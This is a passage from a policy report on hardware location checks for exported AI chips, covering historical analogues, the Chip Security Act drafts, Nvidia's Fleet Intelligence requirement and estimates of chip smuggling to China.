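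Later that year New Jersey's attorney general decided that the iP1 did not trigger the mandate. According to NRA-ILA (2023), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, the pistol did not meet the law's definition because anyone could fire it while the watch was within range. The law was probably not the only thing that kept buyers away. The gun cost about $1,800 with the watch, and in 2017 a hacker showed that he could fire it without the watch with about $15 worth of magnets.

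New Jersey replaced the mandate in July 2019. The new law requires dealers to offer a smart gun but lets them keep selling ordinary ones, according to FOX 29's *Murphy signs bill aimed at making smart guns available*. The requirement starts only once a state commission has approved a model, according to *Smart Guns in New Jersey* by Giffords, a group that supports gun control.

Chip legislation could backfire in the same way if it required every company to adopt a location check as soon as one company had a working product. Competitors, and customers who disliked location checks, would then want the first product to fail. Setting a fixed date for everyone, as with stability control, avoids this incentive.

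### Tracking dots and banknote detection

Many colour laser printers add a pattern of yellow dots to every page. The dots are less than a millimetre across and hard to see without a magnifying glass or blue light. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) decoded one pattern. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* reports that the pattern contained the date and time of printing and the printer's serial number.

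The US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, admitted making an agreement with selected manufacturers. Pinsent Masons' *Secret tracking codes in laser printers cracked* names Xerox and Canon among them. *Tracking dots in printers* (2016), a history based almost entirely on government documents, describes cooperation between some twenty governments and the printer industry, with no public debate. By then many printers had carried the dots for twenty years.

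A related system tries to prevent counterfeiting. Many banknotes carry a pattern of small circles, and colour copiers that recognise it may block the copy. A group of central banks also developed software that detects images of banknotes, and supplied it to makers of printers and graphics programs. Adobe added it to Photoshop in 2003 without telling customers, who discovered it within months when the program would not open their scans of money.

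No general US law required either system. A few companies made most of the machines, and they had good reason to cooperate because governments might otherwise have restricted colour copiers. The features cost buyers little and did not interfere with ordinary printing. Customers who had never heard of the features could hardly look for a printer without them. EFF later published its *List of Printers Which Do or Do Not Display Tracking Dots*, but it was a poor shopping guide, since it warns that any colour laser printer may carry some kind of tracking code, even if nobody has found yellow dots in its output.

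AI accelerators also come from a few companies, which could make a similar agreement, but it would be much harder to keep secret. Large customers employ engineers who examine the chips and their network traffic, and finding a hidden tracking feature would confirm the suspicions that China expressed about the H20. Printer companies lost little business when the tracking dots became public, but their customers were not deciding whether to trust a foreign government with a national data centre.

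### The ten cases compared

The table puts these four cases beside the six computer controls described earlier.

| Feature | Who mainly benefits | Who chooses | Was a substitute without it on sale? | Did the law require it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | Police and intelligence agencies | Phone buyers | Yes, including software | No | Few sales outside government |
| Pentium III serial number | Websites and software sellers | Intel, then PC makers and users | Yes, from AMD | No | Intel dropped it from the next processor |
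| Nvidia's mining limit | Gamers and Nvidia | Nvidia | Yes, from AMD and Nvidia itself | No | Programmers defeated it; Nvidia removed it |
| Trusted Platform Module | Owners, employers and Microsoft | Microsoft and PC makers | Yes at first, rarely later | Not for the general market | In almost every new PC |
| Intel SGX | Film studios on PCs, cloud customers on servers | Intel and its customers | Yes | No | Gone from new PCs, kept in servers |
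| Secure boot | Device makers, and owners in part | Device makers | Not for the same games or apps | No | Lasted for decades |
| Airbags and stability control | People in the car | Buyers and carmakers, then government | Yes, until the mandates took full effect | Yes | In every new car |
| Table-saw brake | Saw users | Buyers and toolmakers | Yes, much cheaper | No; proposal withdrawn in 2025 | Still optional |
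| Smart guns | Gun owners' families and the public | Buyers and dealers | Yes | State mandate never took effect | Very few sales |
| Printer dots and banknote detection | Central banks and police | A few manufacturers | Few known alternatives | No general US law | Spread widely with little notice |

The features that reached nearly a whole market were those buyers could not easily avoid. Congress and NHTSA removed alternatives without the feature for cars, Microsoft largely did so for PCs, and console, phone and printer makers did so for their own products. Where a comparable product without the feature stayed on sale, the feature disappeared or kept only part of the market.

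A safety feature is more likely to survive and spread if it benefits the buyer, but that benefit alone did not make features universal. SGX survived in servers because cloud customers wanted it, and SawStop has been selling saws for more than twenty years. Demand might have brought stability control to 71% of new cars. But most saw buyers still chose a saw without SawStop's brake, even though it protects their own fingers. A location check offers most chip buyers much less, so it would probably spread even less as an option.

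Ten chosen cases cannot prove this pattern. They are well known partly because they succeeded or failed dramatically, and a different selection might look different. Knowing the outcome also makes it easier to decide whether something was a real substitute. Adoption may have led to the mandates too, since a feature is easier to require when it is already becoming common. Stability control was in over a quarter of new vehicles when NHTSA required it, and most new PCs could already provide a TPM when Microsoft required one for Windows 11.

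Price is another possible explanation. Stability control added well under 1% to the price of a typical car, while the brake would have more than doubled the price of the cheapest saws. In the earlier worked example, a safety feature built into every accelerator cost about 0.4% of the chip's price, so on cost alone it looks more like stability control.

Owners of most of these products have little reason to defeat the safety device, which is the largest difference from AI chips. A driver rarely wants to disable an airbag, but a smuggler wants to defeat a location check and may have millions of dollars to spend on it. Counterfeiters are more like smugglers, but for years they may not have known that the dots existed. Once people knew, researchers could publish software that hides the dots by printing extra ones. A location check required by a public law would have to work against people who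 knew about it from the start.

Partial coverage is less useful against smuggling than against car accidents. Drivers don't choose a car in order to skid, so if 90% of cars have stability control, roughly 90% of skids happen in cars that have it. But smugglers will look for accelerators without a location check, even if only 10% lack one.

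## What does the law require, and how did Nvidia's position change?

As of 4 December 2026, no general US law required exported AI chips to have a location check. The Chip Security Act would require one, and congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet voted on the final package. Exporters could satisfy the published drafts with on-site audits, so the act would not force chipmakers to add anything to the chips themselves. Nvidia argued in 2025 for optional software under the customer's control, but had since made its own tracking tool compulsory for many foreign customers.

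### How the bill reached the defence package

Cotton introduced the Senate bill on 8 May 2025. A week later Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version. It had eight original sponsors, four from each party, according to a list by FDD Action (2026), a group that endorsed the bill.

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in August 2025 that officials were also discussing software or physical changes to chips that would improve location tracking (Taipei Times, 2025). So at that point the administration had not ruled out new hardware.

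After the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 to advance the bill on 26 March 2026, Huizenga said it had benefited from technical help from the administration and feedback from industry, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The bill still needed votes in both chambers. Supporters tried to attach it to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

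By mid-July, senior senators planned to add it to their version of the defence bill along with two other chip bills, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. But a Senate vote to begin debating the defence bill failed on 14 July because Democrats objected to the war with Iran and the bill's cost, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House passed its own version eight days later.

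Support for the chip restrictions grew in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers circulated revised wording and that House leaders of both parties favoured adding the restrictions to the final bill. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the banking committee, gave the last approval needed. Eastland's unnamed sources said the chip bills had changed little in the negotiations.

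The agreement made passage likely, but both chambers still had to approve the package and the president had to sign it. A year earlier, Nvidia had led a successful lobbying effort, with White House backing, to remove another chip measure from the defence bill, which would have given American companies first claim on AI chips. The Chip Security Act had at least survived the stage at which, according to Eastland, the administration usually lobbies for final changes.

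### What an exporter would have to do

The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) contains a full draft dated 29 August 2025, which Huizenga offered as an amendment to that year's defence bill. The House committee approved a later version in March 2026, and lawmakers revised it again in November, so the final deadlines and duties may differ. The June 2026 amendment has similar provisions on incentives and cost studies, which suggests that much of the structure survived.

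The draft defines the chips it covers by their export-control categories, chiefly 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Commerce could narrow the definition to products marketed for AI data centres. Gaming cards would then be exempt, even if someone bought them in bulk for AI training. The duties would fall on the company that designs a chip, so TSMC would not have to add anything to chips it only fabricates for others.

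Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require covered chips to have a location verification mechanism before anyone exports them, re-exports them to another country or transfers them within a foreign country. A chip already in a Malaysian data centre would not need one until its owner moved it to another country or passed it to someone else, so chips already abroad would come under the rule slowly, if at all.

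The draft accepts several kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic certifications by a company with its headquarters in the United States, or by its subsidiary, that every chip is accounted for;
- timed replies to a landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other method that Commerce finds can verify location with significant confidence.

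A company could use certifications only if Commerce accepted that the company kept continuous and secure control of the chips. This option would suit a large American cloud company with its own data centres in Asia. A Malaysian neocloud could not certify itself, so it would need an audit, a timed check or another approved method. Foreign companies could therefore face more inconvenience, even though the same rule covered everyone's chips.

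Export licence holders would also have to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or had gone to the wrong user. The same duty would apply to tampering, including failed attempts to fool the location check. The duty depends on the audits or checks that come with it, because a company that never looked for violations would have little to report.

The August draft could give the government more information than supporters describe. In its reply to critics, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that companies would keep the location data and notify officials only if there was a problem. But the draft would let Commerce verify locations itself, keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, and demand the information it needed from licence holders. Officials could build a central register, though they would not receive a live feed.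 The drafters had not settled the details and left a question in the text about what record they meant.

The version the committee approved in March 2026 seems to go further. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), companies that make, sell or transfer advanced chips without needing a licence would also have to provide information on request. The office expects this to cost them less than $214 million a year, because they should already have the information.

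### How the drafts moved away from hardware

The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an edited draft dated 15 July 2025, shows what the bill's drafters changed.

| Provision | Earlier wording | July 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for location checks | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| Relation of chip to mechanism | Chip "outfitted with" it | Chip "secured by" it |
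| Commerce's first response to a better mechanism | Develop requirements | Develop incentives, such as faster licensing |
| Study of ways to verify what chips are running | Included | Removed |
| Study of ways to alter how illegally acquired chips function | Included | Removed |

The small change from "outfitted with" to "secured by" is important because outfitting a chip means adding something to it, while securing it can include inspections that leave its design unchanged. The two deleted studies could have led towards workload monitoring and usage limits. Without them, the bill deals almost entirely with where chips are.

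The August draft also states that nothing in the act may be construed as requiring Commerce to mandate a hardware-based location check. Like the clause on kill switches quoted earlier, this means the act doesn't require Commerce to impose the measure, but it doesn't forbid Commerce from doing so. The Action Fund's statement that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches is therefore too strong. Commerce would still have trouble justifying a kill switch under an act about location, but a clearer prohibition would reassure buyers more.

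Hardware could return later. Commerce would have two years after enactment to assess whether the first mechanisms needed improvement. If it identified improvements, it would have to make them compulsory within another two years, while giving priority to confidentiality and cybersecurity. If the act became law in December 2026 on these terms, a stronger mechanism might not be compulsory until December 2030. (The draft also makes the report on the assessment due a year before the assessment itself, apparently by mistake.)

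The draft would also require Commerce to assess each year how well American chips competed with foreign ones. If too many foreign chips without location checks were in use, Commerce could first try to extend US controls to those chips. If that did not solve the problem, it could waive any of the act's requirements after giving Congress seven days' notice and a quantitative analysis. Buyers who switched to foreign suppliers to avoid tracking could therefore help end the tracking requirement for everyone.

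### Why audits would leave the chip unchanged

An American company that exported 10,000 accelerators to a data centre in Malaysia could comply with the August draft by paying an auditor to visit periodically and confirm that all the chips are there. The chips could be identical to those it sells in Texas, because the act would not require any new feature to be present in the silicon or switched on.

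Politicians sometimes describe the bill as requiring more than it does. According to Eastland, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that any chip leaving the country should be tagged so that officials could tell which country it went to. The draft covers only certain data-centre products, and an auditor with a list of serial numbers could satisfy it without a tag.

A law that accepts audits could still encourage companies to adopt remote checks, because site visits become expensive for a large fleet. If each audit cost $20,000, an invented figure, and every site needed four a year, audits would cost $80,000 per site annually. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. At the low estimate, the servers would be cheaper than audits above about 31 sites, and at the high estimate, above about 156. Even if audit prices differ, a chipmaker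 with hundreds of customers should have a reason to build one shared system, while a company with a single foreign data centre may prefer an inspector.

The requirement would also begin only when someone exported a chip legally, so a smuggler who bought accelerators in the United States and shipped them out without a licence would avoid the audit. A location check that ran by default on every chip, including those sold in the United States, could help detect such smuggling, but the August draft does not require one.

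### Is the requirement feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the main trade association for American chipmakers, came out against the bill three weeks before the committee vote. In *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the association's president, John Neuffer, says it cannot support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He also warns that complex and costly security features could undermine trust in American chips.

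The objection to on-chip mechanisms does not apply to a draft that accepts audits. Auditors have long counted equipment, and nobody doubts that they can count accelerators. "Untested" is a fairer description of timed replies. Researchers have shown that the method works in a rudimentary prototype on the H100, but not across a worldwide fleet whose owners may be trying to cheat. Estimates of the time needed to introduce it range from about one year to four, so some companies might miss a one-year deadline if timed replies were their only option.

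Trade associations had raised similar objections in an earlier letter, which the Action Fund answered by the end of 2025. The associations wanted companies to validate the technology "at a global deployment scale" before the law took effect. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22 because nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. It also cites Nvidia's statement that software-based location checks are technically feasible to develop.

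That statement helps the supporters, but a company can develop software that reports locations correctly for honest customers without knowing how often a smuggler could fool the software. Introducing the requirement gradually would address much of the industry's concern. Audits could satisfy the law in the first year while companies tried timed replies on part of their fleets and measured false alarms. The drafts leave room for this, and for data centres with no outside connection to use audits or certifications instead.

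Other opponents would rather strengthen existing enforcement. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that Congress should give BIS more money and staff instead of making companies track chips. BIS will need staff to investigate missing chips under either approach. The Congressional Budget Office notes that the act's additional spending depends on Congress providing the money separately. Without that money, BIS could receive many more reports but be unable to follow them up.

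Foster, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor in the House, says Nvidia was less doubtful in private. He told MIT Technology Review, according to Infobae, that company representatives readily agreed in technical discussions that they could meet the bill's requirements, but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster said he had not asked why the company did not adopt tracking voluntarily.

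Foster's account, if accurate, would be awkward for Nvidia, which belongs to the association that called the requirements potentially infeasible. But the account comes from one participant, who wants the bill to pass. It is unclear whether the representatives meant timed replies or only audits and certifications, which are much easier to promise. The tool that Nvidia later required its customers to use is better evidence of what the company can do.

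### From an optional tool to a condition

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as software that customers could choose to install, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Less than a year later, some customers had to use it.

| Date | Who had to use it | Consequence of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Nobody | None |
| November 2026 | Cloud companies in Southeast Asia seeking official partner status | No partner status |
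| 30 November 2026 | Neoclouds outside the United States | Not disclosed |

The partner programme gave Nvidia leverage. Official partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The tool was still voluntary for everyone else, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used it. Nvidia had not said whether existing partners would have to enrol to keep their status.

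The 30 November announcement extended the requirement well beyond Southeast Asia. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes Nvidia as saying that the tool would let customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. The company also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. CBS News describes the requirement as covering "some" overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI, so its exact reach is uncertain.

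Its enforcement is uncertain too. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia did not disclose a procedure or penalty for customers who fail to comply. Nvidia's strongest penalty is probably to refuse to supply new chips. That would matter to a neocloud that wants to expand, but much less to a company that already has all the chips it needs and plans to disappear.

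### Why did Nvidia change course?

The timing suggests that Nvidia changed its position in response to congressional scrutiny of its export compliance. Lawmakers wanted to know how its chips had reached China and whether the company had done enough to prevent it. On 23 November, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian firms to its Entity List of companies that face special export restrictions. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer under investigation for suspected smuggling, denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions from three House committees on 1 December and from the Senate banking committee on 3 December.

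Nvidia announced the neocloud requirement the day before the first of those appearances. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* reports that Nvidia also created three senior security and compliance posts, and that it had set up a board committee on national security and export controls earlier in the month.

Commerce's new rules on remote access to chips, which Nvidia promised to apply worldwide, may also have played a part. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, notes that both these rules and the tracking requirement affect Nvidia's business partners in Malaysia and Singapore. The company may have wanted to show that it could supervise customers there before the government restricted its sales further. It may also have expected the Chip Security Act to pass and decided to comply early. These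 motives are hard to separate, but a technical breakthrough is an unlikely explanation because the tool had been generally available since May.

Nvidia has not accepted that diversion is a large problem. According to Infobae, it told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the known cases were tiny compared with the computing capacity China already had. It could hold that view and still require tracking, because refusing had become politically riskier.

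Nvidia's other reported measures deal with who uses the chips, which location checks can't show. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia has halved its list of pre-approved Asian buyers and told cloud providers that at least 51% of the computing they provide must go to customers outside China. An auditor would need customer records to check that share.

### How much does the requirement cover?

Nvidia's figure of more than 100,000 GPUs is about 0.5% of all frontier AI chips in use. If Nvidia made only half of those chips, the tool would cover about 1% of its products. The figure is also much smaller than the nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that Commerce had approved for Chinese buyers by May 2026, according to Lau and colleagues, although none had shipped by then.

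Coverage should rise as foreign neoclouds comply, but even if they all did, most of the world's AI computing power would remain outside the requirement. Five large American companies held about 71% of that power at the end of 2025, and foreign neoclouds share the remaining 29% with American neoclouds, AI developers, governments and all of China. Covering only the foreign neoclouds may be enough to catch smugglers, if they include the riskiest buyers, but it would not be enough to monitor AI development.

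Nvidia could also drop the requirement once Congress lost interest, and it can't impose the tool on customers of AMD or other rivals. The Chip Security Act would be harder to reverse and would apply to every chip designer whose exports it covers. It would reach foreign buyers that are not neoclouds, such as universities and banks. Fleet Intelligence might help Nvidia's customers comply if Commerce accepted its method of establishing a chip's location.

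### When a law did change the chip

Nvidia has changed its hardware quickly when the law set a limit on the hardware itself. In August 2022 the US government told the company that it would need a licence to sell its A100 and H100 accelerators to China. The rule published that October applied to chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes (GB) a second or more and also reached a performance score of 4,800:

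performance score = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

The A100 can perform 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score was 4,992. Its links to other chips ran at 600 GB per second, so it reached both limits. By early November, about ten weeks after the first notice, Nvidia was producing the A800, a version for China. The A800 calculated as fast as the A100, but its links ran at 400 GB per second. That was below one of the two limits, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence. By March 2023, Nvidia had also introduced the H800, a similar variant of the H100.

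These chips complied with the rule but did little to serve its purpose. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The US government had already closed the gap in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test and relying on computing performance, both in total and relative to chip area.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Trillions of 8-bit operations a second | 1,979 | 296 |
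| Performance score | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Links to other chips | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Memory speed | 3,350 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |

Reports of the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China, appeared within weeks. Its score of 2,368 was just below 2,400, one of the thresholds in the new rule. Nvidia had cut computing performance by 85% but kept the fast links and provided faster memory, which is especially useful when a model is answering users. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20 as well, then allowed sales to resume in July.

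This history weakens any claim that chip designs change too slowly to respond to regulation. But Nvidia was reducing or switching off capabilities that its chips already had, which is much easier than adding a secure new mechanism. It also risked losing a large market. The Chip Security Act would give it no comparable reason to redesign a chip, since an audit would be enough to keep exports legal. The variants went mainly to China while buyers elsewhere continued to get the ordinary versions, which shows that an export rule can create a special product without changing the commodity chip.

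The Chip Security Act would let officials find diverted processors but not disable them. Foster's planned bill on operating licences would come closer to changing the chip itself. An auditor who visits a few times a year can't check a processor's licence every time the processor connects, so the check would have to be built into the chip, its firmware or the equipment that connects it.

His party will control both chambers from January 2027, which improves the plan's chances of a hearing. But he has not published the text of a bill, and Democrats who support location checks may not support a power to stop chips from working. The outcome would also depend on how the bill defined an advanced processor. If it used a performance threshold, Nvidia would again have a reason to design a chip that scored just below it.

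## How far does control of the chip supply chain reach?

Four American companies, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, designed about 97% of the AI computing power that the main suppliers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. If all four built a safety feature into every accelerator, nearly all new AI computing power would have it. Governments have the most control over a chip before it leaves the factory, and less once it can be smuggled or rented through the cloud. American rules barely affect the chips that China designs and makes for itself.

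### From the design to the data centre

The table shows an accelerator's supply chain stage by stage. The design shares come from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which counts H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million of them that quarter and Google shipped 976,000.

| Step | Who does it | What a government could require | What an inspector could check |
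|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia 66%, Google 22%, AMD 5%, Amazon 5%, Huawei 3% | The feature and its firmware | The design files |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML, the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet machines | Sales and servicing only for approved factories | Where each machine is |
| Fabrication | TSMC, with 72.5% of contract chipmaking and almost all advanced logic chips | Production only for approved designers | Whether chips match the design, and how many there are |
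| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Supply only for approved accelerators | How much memory each buyer gets |
| Packaging and testing | TSMC and specialist firms | A working feature and a registered key | Whether each chip can attest |
| Servers | Super Micro, Dell and many others | Identification of the customer | Where each machine goes |
| Ownership | Five American cloud companies, with 71% of the installed stock | Regular reports | Whether the chips are still there and unaltered |

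TSMC took a record 72.5% of global foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung was second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4% (The Tribune, *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). These figures cover all kinds of chips, including simple ones for televisions, so they understate how much accelerator designers depend on TSMC.

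Only the designer can add a circuit to a chip, because TSMC manufactures the designs its customers supply. But TSMC can refuse an order, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already uses foundries as a checkpoint. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for foundries and packaging firms to make. BIS presumes that certain logic chips made with advanced processes are restricted data-centre chips unless someone shows otherwise. In November 2026 it made this presumption harder to overturn for designers based or owned in a long list of countries that includes China. Those designers now generally need to be on an approved or authorised list, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

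The current rules depend on who designed a chip and how powerful it is. A government could add a safety feature to the conditions for approval, and TSMC would then have to turn away designs that lacked it. No rule requires this yet, but the list and the paperwork already exist.

TSMC, ASML and two of the three memory makers are outside the United States. American law reaches them through foreign direct product rules, which apply US export controls to some foreign-made goods produced with American technology. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes how BIS extended its controls in December 2024 to high-bandwidth memory and more foreign-made chipmaking equipment. Using these rules to require safety mechanisms in chips would still depend on allied governments tolerating it.

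Google's and Amazon's own chips supplied more than a quarter of the computing power in Voronoi's count. Epoch AI finds that Google owned more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. A company that designs chips for its own data centres doesn't have to worry that buyers will reject a safety feature. However, it also controls the firmware, the building and the records, so an outside check matters more. A law that applied only to accelerator sales would not cover these chips, but a check at the foundry would. The distinction between in-house and commodity chips is also becoming less clear. Epoch AI (2026) reports that Broadcom, Google's partner on the TPU, planned to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic.

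### Chips already sold and gaming cards

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that suppliers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and estimates that about 16 million were running. Decisions at TSMC can't change chips that have already been sold.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a census of old chips based on chipmakers' sales records. They think it could find the vast majority fairly easily because a few multinational companies own most of them. Inspectors would then make sure that nobody was gathering unprotected chips into a powerful cluster, and manufacturers could recall some for refitting. Aarne and Petrie would set a low threshold for registration because a register is cheap and would help if older chips turned out to be more dangerous than expected.

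Consumer graphics cards are harder to exclude by definition, because the fastest ones are powerful enough to fall under export controls. In January 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 D, a gaming card for China with an advertised AI speed of 2,375 trillion operations a second, compared with 3,352 trillion for the ordinary RTX 5090. But gaming cards have less memory than data-centre accelerators and no fast direct links to each other, which makes them awkward for training a large model. Aarne and Petrie think that most could probably be exempt, and that nobody is ever likely to train a leading model on many home computers. A warehouse full of gaming cards is a more realistic worry, and a register of data centres would deal with it better than a mechanism in every gaming PC.

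### How many chips do smugglers move?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That was about 3% of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's. Epoch gives a 90% probability that the number was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would have provided most of China's AI computing power.

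Epoch reached this figure in two ways. The first started with alleged diversions in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each handled, which gave 700,000. Reporters can study that market fairly openly because selling these chips isn't illegal in China.

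The two results agree, which is reassuring, but both rest on guesses. Epoch's central assumption is that investigators and journalists had detected about a quarter of the diverted computing power, with a plausible range from 10% to 80%. If they had detected 80%, the published cases would account for most of the diversion.

Two cases account for nearly 90% of the computing power on Epoch's list. In one, prosecutors accuse the Super Micro defendants of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch converts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The other involves Megaspeed, the Singapore-based Nvidia customer mentioned earlier. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.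 If the known cases are typical, officials could deal with much of the problem by checking a few large buyers, but they may not be typical, since large frauds leave more evidence than small-scale smuggling.

Tighter controls also made smuggling more profitable. After the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, more than $1 billion of AI chips entered China illegally in about three months, according to a Financial Times report that Epoch cites. Epoch estimates that smugglers moved about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. The 2025 figure averages 120,000 a quarter, almost as many as the 132,000 that Huawei shipped in the last quarter of that year.

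### Renting instead of smuggling

Chinese companies can also rent chips located abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. He also said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Meta had roughly that much capacity worldwide at the start of 2024, according to Patel. Epoch leaves rented computing power out of its smuggling estimate because US rules generally allowed companies to rent it.

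The Commerce Department restricted it in November 2026. Its rule took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which means it is in force while the department accepts comments until 19 January 2027. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million points of "total processing performance" to a company based in China or another restricted country. The points are the performance scores used in earlier export rules, in which an H100 scores 15,832:

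12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750. At full speed, 758 H100s would take about five months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The limit therefore allows ordinary business use but makes it hard to train a leading model without a licence.

The rule applies even to chips that left the United States years ago. A data centre in Malaysia needs a new authorisation to start using its existing accelerators to provide that much computing power to a Chinese customer. Data centres already doing so have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers training a model for a Chinese company, so the customer can't avoid it by asking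 an intermediary for the finished model.

The rule relies on paperwork to identify customers. Suppliers have to find out who owns a data centre's customers, and if the data centre won't say, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use. A data centre that lies may still pass, and hardware would add little, since neither attestation nor a location check shows who is paying to use a chip.

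The same rule created the licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. American-owned recipients are exempt if the parties report each month. BIS will judge applications case by case. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that the department has not explained what factors it will consider, or what happens to a data centre that has applied but still has no licence when the 90 days run out.

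### What the pending bills would add

| Measure | Main target | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department rule | Rented access, five risky destinations, foundries | In force since 19 November |
| AI Overwatch Act | Licensed sales of the best chips to China | In the agreed defence package, awaiting votes |
| Match Act | Machines that China needs to make its own chips | In the agreed defence package, awaiting votes |
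| Remote Access Security Act | Rental of computing power | Passed by the House, not yet law |

The AI Overwatch Act began as a check on the president. In January 2026 the Commerce Department made it possible to license sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, on conditions published in the Federal Register (2026). Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American users, and buyers had to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) describes the bill as modelled on Congress's review of major arms sales. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026), the bill as introduced would have given Congress 30 days' notice of certain licences. Congress could have blocked them by enacting a joint resolution, which normally needs the president's signature.

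By December the bill had become more direct. Eastland reports that the bill aims to stop sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months and to limit remote access by Chinese AI companies. The White House helped write the remote-access provisions, but as of 11 November it had not endorsed the bill, according to The Korea Times.

The proposed MATCH Act deals with chip production inside China. American toolmakers may not service machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the Netherlands and Japan still let ASML and Tokyo Electron do so. As introduced in April 2026, the bill gave allies 150 days to match American controls before the United States would apply its own rules to their companies. Negotiators have since softened the bill's servicing ban, so that companies could maintain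 restricted machines with American permission. ASML has a lot at stake, since it expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year.

These measures would make computing power without safety features scarcer for Chinese companies, which could make such features in American chips more effective. But none of the measures would put a safety feature in a chip, and they would give China more reason to build a supply chain that American rules can't reach.

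### Would a mandate push buyers towards Huawei?

Supporters of licensed exports argue that if American companies can't sell in China, Chinese companies will take their place. A mandatory safety feature could have a similar effect if foreign buyers distrusted it. Nvidia sold almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips in China before the United States restricted sales in April 2025. When the United States allowed sales again, China's government, which had summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors, limited imports itself. Chinese chip manufacturing is also growing. SMIC's revenue rose 20% between the first and second quarters of 2026, to about $3 billion.

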